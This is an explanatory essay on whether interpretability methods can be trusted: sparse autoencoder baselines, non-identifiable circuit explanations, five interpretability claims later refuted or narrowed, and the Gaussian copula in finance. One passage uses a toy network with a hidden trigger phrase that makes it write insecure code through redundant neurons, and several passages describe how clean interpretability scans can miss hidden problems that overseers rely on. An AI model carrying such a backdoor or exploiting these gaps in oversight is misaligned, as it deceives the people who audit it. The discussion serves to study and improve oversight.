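Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model write a short description of each one, such as "dates". They then give a model texts with some words marked, and it uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words. The more often it is right, the higher the feature's automatic interpretability score.

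Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated this score for SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained SAEs on versions of the same models with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. A high score therefore requires a consistent link between words and activity, which a network can have without any training. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and would score very well, but it would show little about what the network has learned.

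Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the score did not capture. In the later layers of trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had used such scores to tell the two apart. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

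### Sparse autoencoders that are partly random

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether standard scores can show that an SAE has found a network's true features. The researchers first built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on it, each with room for exactly that many features.

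In the more realistic version, some features were common and others rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other designs explained about 67% of the variance and recovered three of the 3,200 features.

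Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real models the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. An SAE learns when each feature is active and which direction in the network's activity it corresponds to. A "frozen decoder" keeps the directions at their random starting values, and a "frozen encoder" does the same for the patterns that activate each feature. A "soft-frozen decoder" lets the directions move a limited distance from their starting values.

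The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. On editing, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. An edit succeeds if, for example, it changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

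These headline figures come from whichever partly random SAE scored best on each measure. The table shows each type separately, for one SAE design on one layer of Gemma 2, an openly available language model.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

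Training clearly improves an SAE, and no single baseline matches the ordinary SAE on every measure. Across two language models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with one found in training (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Soft-frozen features could therefore align with true ones far more closely than random directions would, which may be why they work so well for editing. When the researchers raised the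 limit to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68.

The frozen decoder is a more informative comparison for probing. Guessing would score 0.50. An ordinary SAE beats that by 0.22, and an SAE with frozen, random directions beats it by 0.19. Korznikov and colleagues think the size of the SAE helps to explain why the gap is so small. The test picks whichever feature best matches a concept, and among more than 70,000 features, some will match by chance, much as some of the salmon's voxels appeared active by chance.

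### Two explanations that pass the same test

A null baseline cannot rule out every false explanation, because even when a network has clearly learned a task, several incompatible accounts of how it performs the task may fit all the evidence. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always predict different data, so that enough data would determine the true values.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this definition to explanations. Researchers first choose which questions to ask about a network, including questions about what would happen if they changed part of it. They also choose which kinds of explanation to allow, and a measure *D* of how far a predicted answer is from the network's real one. The error of an explanation *e* is then:

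*L*(*e*) = average over all questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer that *e* predicts)

The problem is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, ignoring irrelevant differences such as the order of the features.

The paper gives a minimal example of a non-identifiable problem. A concrete version is a network that writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Neurons A and B both detect the phrase, and the network writes insecure code if either is active. One researcher claims that A alone causes the behaviour, and another claims that B alone does.

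A common test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. The network still writes insecure code in response to the trigger when B is switched off, so the explanation "A alone" passes. "B alone" also passes, because the behaviour remains when A is switched off. The two explanations contradict each other and are both false, even though each also correctly predicts the network's output for every possible prompt.

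In the table below, 1 means insecure code and 0 means normal code.

| Situation | Network | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "A or B" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger, A forced off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger, B forced off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No trigger, A forced on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No trigger, B forced on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

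The common test fails because it never checks what "A alone" predicts when A is off. If researchers score every explanation on all six situations, only "A or B" has no errors, so they can identify the correct explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation would not have helped, because the two false ones are equally simple and both are simpler than the true one.

A developer who believed "A alone" might disable A and tell an overseer that the problem was fixed. The network would still write insecure code through B, and the developer would find out only by testing the trigger again. In real networks, researchers have removed components that seemed important and found that others compensated. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the competing explanations, and a backup route may operate only in some contexts. The paper notes that even in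 toy networks, an exhaustive search found many incompatible circuits that were all faithful by the usual test and as small as possible.

Some researchers believe that each network implements one true algorithm, which they hope to recover. The paper does not dispute this, but points out that they would still need evidence that singles the algorithm out.

### Four different failures

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility.

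| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Chance or arbitrary choices affect the result | Active voxels in a dead salmon | Statistical corrections, more data, repeated runs |
| Poor fit | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind describes the network badly | An attribution graph that consists mostly of error nodes | Another kind of explanation |
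| Several equally good explanations | The evidence fits incompatible explanations equally well | "A alone" and "B alone" | More informative interventions, or tighter limits on the explanations allowed |
| Measuring something other than what is claimed | The measurement is right, but the claim is about something else | Using a probe's accuracy to show that BERT has learned to work out sentiment | A null baseline |

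Of the four problems, only a poor fit gives a low score that would warn an overseer. The other three can occur even when the score is excellent. More data would not solve all four. With a million film reviews, researchers could measure the probe's accuracy on BERT very precisely, but they still would not know how much of that accuracy came from BERT's training.

One study can suffer from several failures at once. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds the activity, while the usual claim is that the SAE has found the true features. Many sets of features can also rebuild the same activity about equally well, so the score could not have shown which set was the true one.

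### What a failed null check discredits

The argument's third premise, that the usual checks do not reliably separate true explanations from false ones, is right about several common checks when researchers use them alone: explained variance, automatic interpretability scores, probe accuracy compared with guessing, and the impression that a picture looks right. For instance, the 78% explained variance for Claude 3.5 Haiku does not show that the model uses the features.

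A failed null check discredits the score, but the findings behind it may still be true. Suppose half of an SAE's features reflect something the network has learned. If 90% of those features pass a test and 85% of the others do too, a feature that passes has a 51% chance of being genuine, compared with 50% before the test. The pass adds almost no information, but it isn't evidence against the feature. An overseer who sees it may wrongly feel 90% sure that the feature is genuine.

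Interventions, such as Anthropic's swap of Texas for California, can still provide evidence for a particular feature. A random network could not have answered "Austin" before the swap or "Sacramento" after it. This is much stronger evidence than a high interpretability score, but an edit can work by activating a route that the network does not normally use, and partly random SAEs can also produce successful edits.

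Defenders of interpretability can also point out that some findings pass these tests, including the map of places in Pythia, the simplest highlighting method and the middle-layer probes for parts of speech. They can argue that false confidence reflects careless practice more than a limit of the field, and that careful practice need not take much work. Some null baselines require only one more run of the network, without retraining, and 20 random copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold. Others prefer to judge explanations by whether they help with practical tasks. That is reasonable, but it also requires a baseline, such as the performance of the auditors in earlier experiments who worked without any explanation.

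This defence works best against measuring the wrong thing and helps much less when several explanations fit equally well. A random network would not write insecure code whenever the trigger phrase appeared, so the explanation "A alone" would easily pass a null check and still be false.

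## Interpretability claims that were later overturned or narrowed

The two-neuron network that writes insecure code is invented, but researchers have also reported real findings that passed their tests and later turned out to be false or to mean less than they seemed to. Each of the five cases below has one of three labels. *Refuted* means later evidence shows the claim is false. *Narrowed* means the original observations hold up but support a weaker conclusion or apply in fewer situations. *Disputed* means researchers accept much the same measurements but disagree about what they show.

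### A neuron for song titles

Researchers can label a neuron, like an SAE feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on BERT with 164,246 questions from Quora. The questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meanings of particular songs, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles.

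The team then gave BERT other texts. In passages from Wikipedia, the sentences that activated the same neuron most strongly described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. These results refute the idea that neuron 221 stands for song titles. Many other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

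Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were not simply imaginary. But they also saw a pattern in 82% of the sets that came from random directions in BERT's activity, which makes a clear pattern poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

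BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so if one question about a song activates a neuron strongly, other questions about songs probably will too, whatever the neuron does. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the examples that activate a neuron most strongly differ from one collection to the next. The annotators also contributed to the apparent patterns, since some of them reported patterns almost three times as often as others.

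Bolukbasi and colleagues still found some meaningful directions. They checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still far more than would do so in all four by chance.

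The team arrived at the song-title reading of neuron 221 in its own pilot experiments and corrected it in the same paper, so nobody outside the team had time to be misled. Some later researchers applied the lesson. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws each neuron's top examples from a mixed collection and reports that they come from at least two kinds of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activates most strongly on only one kind.

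### Where a model stores a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a language model keeps a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save its internal activity.
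2. They add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which usually makes it fail.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the saved activity at one layer and one word.

The effect of the restored activity is:

effect = probability of "Seattle" with noise and one part restored − probability of "Seattle" with noise

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activity at layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring the processing layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that processing layers in the middle of the network store facts. They then built ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one such layer, for example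 so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, 99.8% of the edits worked.

Editing the place that tracing had pointed to did change the fact, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the researchers had chosen the place from averages over many facts. Eleven months later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked facts one at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, and measured how well ROME could edit each fact at different layers.

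Edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These figures make tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

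The findings of Hase and colleagues narrow the original claim by Meng and colleagues. Tracing still shows which activity carries information about a fact while the model answers, and it correctly suggested that edits work best at the end of the subject's name, but it does not show which layer to edit. A successful edit is also not evidence that the edited layer held the fact. Meng and colleagues never claimed that each fact had a single location, since they had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They tested only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

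ROME is still used, although the reasoning that produced it has not held up. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing models' moral judgements, describes ROME as a way of identifying the layers responsible for a fact, but applies it at a preset layer without causal tracing.

### A patch that creates what it seems to find

Information in a network is often spread over many neurons, so researchers study directions in its activity as well as single neurons and layers. In March 2023, Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction that changes a model's answer in a chosen way when researchers patch it. In a small network that solved a logical task, the search recovered an exact step-by-step computation that examining single neurons would not have revealed. Researchers may conclude from a successful search that the model stores the information along that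 direction.

Eight months later, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this conclusion can fail, using a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x* and has three hidden neurons with the values (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is:

output = 0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron + 1 × third neuron = *x*

The third neuron carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could have one but is always zero.

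Suppose a researcher wants to make the network treat an input of 1 as if it were 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. The researcher patches along the direction that points equally towards the first and second neurons, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as intended. Neither of the first two neurons affects the output in normal use, but the researcher could easily conclude from this result that they carry the input. The first neuron supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the second neuron, which can affect the output.

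Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". It uses the order of the names to do this. In the processing part of layer 8, the researchers found a direction that seemed to hold this order. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, yet patching all the activity in that part of the layer made the preference slightly stronger. When they removed the portion of the direction that cannot affect anything later in the network, patching what remained reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

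The method also clearly succeeded in the main channel that carries information between layers. There it found a direction that reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. Without its ineffective portion, the direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the search method, which several of them had helped to invent, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the suspicious patch had changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failed search rather than a misleading success. They also think the 46.7% figure exaggerates the effect, because a model's preference can halve when the probability of an answer drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by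 noting that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so three patches of this strength would be enough to change it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also used the toy network to argue against its inventors. Raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the third neuron's direction has a portion with no effect. They calculated that removing this portion leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the test would reject the one direction everybody considers correct.

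That result depends on the direction's length. Removing the ineffective portion shortens the direction, and the reply uses it at that shorter length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patches with directions of length 1. After rescaling to length 1, the third neuron keeps its full effect, but so does the misleading direction, because the network has only one output. The toy network shows how a patch can mislead, but it can't show that the test detects the problem.

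The two teams agree on the main measurements. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search and changed the answer in 70% of cases through the main channel and 4% through the processing part of layer 8. The teams disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu's team regards these directions as an ordinary result of how networks spread information. Makelov and colleagues admit that in the toy network the distinction between real and misleading directions is artificial, since a different choice of axes would swap them. They think the distinction is much less arbitrary in a language model, where swapping the directions would mean mixing the activity of separate components.

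This case is disputed, though neither side claims that changing a model's answer is enough to show where the model stores information. Makelov and colleagues also found that patching a direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit, which would help explain why ROME works in layers where tracing does not find the fact.

### Three accounts of one small network

In the fourth case, networks learn to combine shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, including the one that moves nothing. A network receives two of them and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other, which mathematicians call multiplication in a permutation group. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which studies the same task, trains networks on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and tests them on the other 8,640. The test pairs combine familiar shuffles in new ways, so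 a network can get them right only by learning the rule. A typical network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and ends up almost perfectly accurate.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, gave the first account in February 2023. Mathematicians can write each shuffle as a square table of numbers, called a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In the simplest version, the matrix has a row and a column for each of the five places, with a 1 where a card moves from one place to another and a 0 everywhere else. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

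1. It looks up the matrices for the two shuffles.
2. It multiplies them.
3. It compares the result with the matrix for each of the 120 possible answers and chooses the best match.

To compare two matrices, the network would multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. For the simple matrices, the total is the number of cards that both shuffles put in the same place. The right answer scores 5, and an answer that differs from it by swapping two cards scores 3. The networks mostly use a smaller matrix, which lowers every score by 1 and doesn't change the ranking.

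Chughtai and colleagues had extensive evidence. Two patterns accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers: the number of matching cards, and whether a shuffle is equivalent to an odd or even number of swaps. Almost all the variation in the input weights came from combinations of the matrices' entries. They could also recover the matrix for the combined shuffle from the hidden neurons almost exactly. That matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the main group of neurons, but removing it made the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else did no harm.

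Ten months later, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave a different account of the same kind of network, in which neurons check where individual cards go. For example, one neuron might help check whether the card that starts first ends up last after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves that card to position *k*, and the second moves the card in position *m* to last place. The first card ends up last exactly when *k* and *m* are the same.

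A neuron can compare the two places by addition. Suppose it assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of *m*, and the same numbers with opposite signs to the values of *k*. If *k* and *m* are both 2, the neuron adds −2 and 2 and gets 0. If *k* is 2 and *m* is 4, it adds −2 and −2 and gets −4. These neurons output zero whenever their total is negative, so this one would output zero in both cases. A second neuron with the signs reversed would output 0 in the first case and 4 in the second, so it would detect the difference.

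There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together they identify the combined shuffle. The networks also group shuffles into other sets, known as cosets, and use them on the same principle. None of this requires the network to multiply matrices.

The first account had passed its tests because the second predicts the same results. If the network gives a possible answer credit for each card in the right place, the score is the number of matching cards, as in the first account. The input weights also look the same, because the numbers that a neuron assigns to the five places are combinations of the simple matrix's entries. Either method would also fail without the information about the combined shuffle.

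| Test | Prediction if the network multiplies matrices | Prediction if it checks where cards go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the scores of possible answers | More matching cards, higher score | More matching cards, higher score | As both predict |
| Examine the input weights | Combinations of matrix entries | Combinations of matrix entries | As both predict |
| Remove information about the combined shuffle | Network fails | Network fails | As both predict |
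| Examine the numbers that neurons add | No particular pattern | A few distinct values | A few distinct values |
| Let neurons output the size of their total, ignoring its sign | No improvement expected | Each check becomes more exact | Accuracy stays at 100% and error falls |

Only the last two tests distinguish between the accounts. Stander and colleagues noticed the distinct values, built their account on them, and then devised the last test to check it. They also looked directly for the matrices and their multiplication, and found neither except in the trivial case of odd and even shuffles, where each matrix is a single number.

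In October 2024, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues) reported structure that both earlier teams had missed. For the type of matrix the networks use most, the five places correspond to five evenly spaced directions, and each shuffle's matrix rearranges these directions among themselves. The neurons in a circuit all take their numbers from a single shared direction. The matrices in the first account and the cancelling numbers in the second therefore describe the same mechanism.

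The team then tested all three accounts by trying to turn them into mathematical proofs. Running a small network on all 14,400 pairs gives its accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Understanding the network should make it possible to prove, with less computation, that it gets at least a certain share of the pairs right. The proof has to allow for every difference between the explanation and the real weights, so a false explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false.

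With the new explanation, the proof ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The team could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. For the remaining 55%, the new explanation may be incomplete, or the proof may make too large an allowance for small differences.

The first account, by Chughtai and colleagues, was later narrowed. They had correctly identified the mathematical structure in the network's weights and the pattern in its scores, but not the steps that connect the two.

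### Sparse autoencoder features as basic units

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to divide the activity of a small language model, and then of Claude 3 Sonnet, into features that people could often interpret. Their results encouraged the idea that features are the basic units of a model's computation. Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Position* that explaining behaviour by individual features assumes that an SAE finds the model's own units, rather than one of many possible ways to divide its activity. They add that the original papers relied on this assumption without stating it.

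In 2025, Leask and colleagues tested the assumption that the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are basic units. As Lin and Liu describe the work, they trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. About a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one. A more serious problem was that many of the larger SAE's features were combinations of simpler ones. Neither SAE therefore gives a list of the model's basic units.

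Google DeepMind also reported negative results in 2025 from using SAEs on practical tasks, and most later evidence has been consistent with this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that the features an SAE learns depend on its training text, and that changing a feature can affect a model's behaviour on some inputs but not on similar ones. In one example, a feature for refusing requests, found using chats, did not carry over to ordinary web text. In the more realistic of Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, SAEs missed most of the true features.

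The narrower claim is that SAEs can help find things, such as the hidden bias against AI regulation in the auditing experiments, but their features are not an inventory of what a model contains.

### Five failures are not a failure rate

| Claim | Outcome | Time until the correction or challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 221 in BERT stands for song titles | Refuted | None (same paper) |
| Tracing a fact shows where to edit it | Narrowed | 11 months |
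| A patch that changes the answer shows where the information is | Disputed | 8 months, with a reply 2 months later |
| Small networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices | Narrowed | 10 months, with a further revision 10 months later |
| SAE features are a model's basic units | Narrowed | About 16 months |

This section covers only claims that were later overturned or narrowed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often interpretability claims fail. Researchers would have to retest a random sample of published claims to make that estimate. Some findings have held up under harder tests, such as the map of places in Pythia.

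We should also expect corrections in a healthy science, and the people involved behaved well. Bolukbasi and colleagues overturned their own finding. Nanda helped write both the first account of the shuffling networks and the paper on misleading patches. He also encouraged Stander's team not to hold back in its criticism. Wu, Geiger and colleagues wrote a reply to the paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who gave them feedback on a draft.

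The original measurements were mostly correct, but people drew mistaken conclusions from them. Neuron 221 does respond strongly to questions about songs, and ROME does change the facts a model states. Stander and colleagues write of their own early results: "The facts we had observed were incontrovertible, but their reason was unclear."

These cases strengthen the argument's third premise, that the usual checks are unreliable. In three of them, the misleading evidence came from interventions, which are a harder test than most. An edit changed a fact that a network stated, a patch changed an answer, and removing part of a network's activity destroyed its performance. Each result was real but also fit a different explanation.

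Other researchers were also unusually well placed to correct these claims. They could download GPT-2 and GPT-J or retrain the shuffling networks. For the shuffling networks, they also had every possible input, a well-understood branch of mathematics and only 128 neurons to examine, yet three teams took 20 months to reach the current account. An overseer is more likely to see claims about models with many billions of weights, which outsiders often cannot inspect.

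### An overseer who acted before the correction

Relying on these claims before they were corrected would not always have led to a worse decision. The mistake about the shuffling networks would not have harmed anyone who only wanted to know whether the networks worked, because they could find out by running all 14,400 pairs. A developer would probably have noticed a misleading patch when trying to use it. If they had disabled the processing part of layer 8 to stop GPT-2 Small from using the order of names, the model's behavior would have stayed almost the same.

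The claim about facts could have done more damage. Suppose that in 2022 a developer had traced a dangerous fact to one layer, edited that layer and told a regulator that the fact was gone. If the regulator had asked about the fact directly, the model would probably have given the new answer. A regulator who believed the fact had been stored only in that layer would have had little reason to ask related questions. But later studies found that editing a fact often doesn't change the model's answers about other facts that follow from it.

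The claim about SAEs is the most worrying for someone who has to approve a model, because a scan can look clean when the SAE simply lacks the feature that would reveal a problem. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden problem, and a single feature would reveal each problem. If the SAE lacks a third of those features, about 33 of the 933 models that pass still have a problem, or roughly 3.5%. The true figure could be higher, since even the larger SAE may lack features. Further tests of the models' behaviour might catch some of those 33, but an overseer who thinks the SAE lists every feature will treat a clean scan as proof of safety, and would approve them all if they stopped testing.

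## The Gaussian copula: a useful simplification that became a standard

Researchers corrected most of those interpretability claims within about a year. In finance, the Gaussian copula, a simplification with known flaws, stayed in use for much longer, and far more money depended on it. It is a formula for estimating how likely many borrowers are to default together. In the decade before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks and credit rating agencies used it and close variants to judge investments built from large pools of loans.

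### Loans, pools and tranches

Suppose a bank puts 1,000 equal loans, worth $100 million in total, into a pool and sells investors the rights to the repayments. Each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting within the year. Some investors want safety and others want high interest, so the bank divides the rights into layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche bears the first losses and earns the most interest. Each higher tranche loses money only after the one below it has lost everything, and the top tranche bears only the losses above 30% of the pool. This type of investment is called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO).

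If lenders recover nothing from loans that default, the pool loses 5% of its value on average, whether the loans default independently or together. But the risk to the top tranche depends on default correlation, the tendency of loans to default at the same time. If the loans default independently, between 3.6% and 6.4% of them will default in about 19 years out of 20, and the top tranche is extremely safe. If they always default together, none default in 19 years out of 20, and in the other year they all default and every tranche loses everything.

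### One hidden score for each loan

The simplest version of the Gaussian copula gives each loan a hidden score, *X*, which represents the borrower's financial health:

*X* = √*ρ* · *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *e*

*M* is a common factor that affects every borrower, such as the state of the economy, and *e* is the luck of one borrower. Both are random numbers from a normal (or Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square roots give *X* the same distribution. The number *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores, so a higher *ρ* means that scores depend more on the common factor and less on each borrower's luck.

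A loan defaults when its score falls below a threshold. For a loan with default probability *p*, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal random number falls below *x* and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For *p* = 5%, the threshold is −1.645.

Once we know the common factor *M*, only luck remains. The loan defaults if *e* is below (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*ρ* · *M*) ÷ √(1 − *ρ*). Each borrower's luck is independent of everyone else's, so in a large pool the share of loans that default will be very close to the probability of this:

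share defaulting = Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*ρ* · *M*) ÷ √(1 − *ρ*))

In a one-in-a-thousand bad year, *M* is −3.09. With *ρ* = 0.1, the value inside Φ is (−1.645 + 0.977) ÷ 0.949 = −0.70, and Φ(−0.70) is about 24%, which is the share of loans that default. The table gives this share for better and worse years, always with *p* = 5%.

| Year | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (*M* = 0) | 4.1% | 2.5% |
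| One-in-ten bad year | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| One-in-a-hundred bad year | 16.9% | 32.9% |
| One-in-a-thousand bad year | 24.1% | 52.3% |

In the one-in-a-thousand year, the top tranche loses nothing if *ρ* is 0.1. If *ρ* is 0.3, the defaults wipe out the 30% beneath it and nearly a third of the tranche itself. Counting all possible years, the tranche has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of losing anything if *ρ* is 0.1 and a 1 in 72 chance if *ρ* is 0.3.

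In a typical year, the pool with the higher correlation has fewer defaults, so an analyst with data from only a few good years could easily mistake it for the safer one.

### Why the formula makes extreme joint failures so rare

Even with the right correlation, a Gaussian copula can be wrong about extreme cases, because the normal distribution determines how it treats them. Statisticians use tail dependence to measure how closely two variables are linked in such cases. They take the chance that one variable is in its worst 5%, given that the other is in its worst 5%, and then repeat the calculation for the worst 1%, 0.1% and so on. Tail dependence is the value this chance approaches as the percentage shrinks towards zero. With a Gaussian copula, it is zero for any correlation below 1.

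To see why, suppose one borrower has the terrible score −*x*. A second borrower's score will then be −*ρx* on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *ρ*²). To do as badly as the first, the second borrower must fall short of this average by another (1 − *ρ*)*x*. Measured in standard deviations, that shortfall is:

*x* · √((1 − *ρ*) ÷ (1 + *ρ*))

The shortfall grows with *x*, so the worse the first borrower's score, the less likely the second is to match it. With *ρ* = 0.3, if the first score is at its one-in-20 level, the second has an 11% chance of being at least as bad. At the one-in-a-thousand level the chance is 1.2%, and at the one-in-a-million level it is 0.02%. The scores are still related, since 1.2% is twelve times the chance for independent scores. But a crisis that ruins almost everyone at once is nearly impossible under the formula.

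In a copula based on Student's *t* distribution, by contrast, the scores share a second random factor that can multiply all of them at once. With three degrees of freedom, a setting that makes extreme values fairly common, and the same *ρ* of 0.3, the chance levels off at about 11% however extreme the first score is. Shah and Steinhardt's *Independence Assumptions (Part 2)* compares the two copulas on a portfolio of mortgages with a correlation of 0.2. With the Gaussian copula, the portfolio is unlikely to fall below 50–60% of its full value, but with the Student's *t* copula it could fall to 30%.

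Tail dependence is only part of the explanation. A loan with a 5% chance of default does not need an extreme score to default, and the Gaussian formula can predict heavy losses if its inputs are pessimistic enough. Raising *p* from 5% to 15% while keeping *ρ* at 0.1 raises the share of loans that default in the one-in-a-thousand year from 24% to 48%, nearly as much as tripling the correlation does.

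### From joint annuities to credit ratings

*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the formula to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who worked on it between 1987 and 1991. Vasicek's firm wanted to help banks swap some of their loans for shares in a larger, more varied pool, and needed to know how often borrowers would default together. Almost no data existed on this, so Vasicek used the most familiar way of modelling correlation, the normal distribution. He could find an exact solution only for a large pool of identical loans.

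Real loans differ from one another, so J.P. Morgan's CreditMetrics, a system for measuring credit risk released in 1997, used simulation instead. The software drew correlated normal random numbers for all the borrowers, counted the defaults, and repeated this many thousands of times.

These models could estimate whether a company would default within a certain period, but not when. David X. Li, a statistician trained in actuarial science, found a solution in research on annuities for married couples. Insurers usually assumed that spouses died independently, although the death of one raises the other's risk of dying. Li's former colleague Jacques Carriere and two co-authors allowed for this "broken heart" effect with a copula and found that doing so reduced the value of a joint annuity by about 5%.

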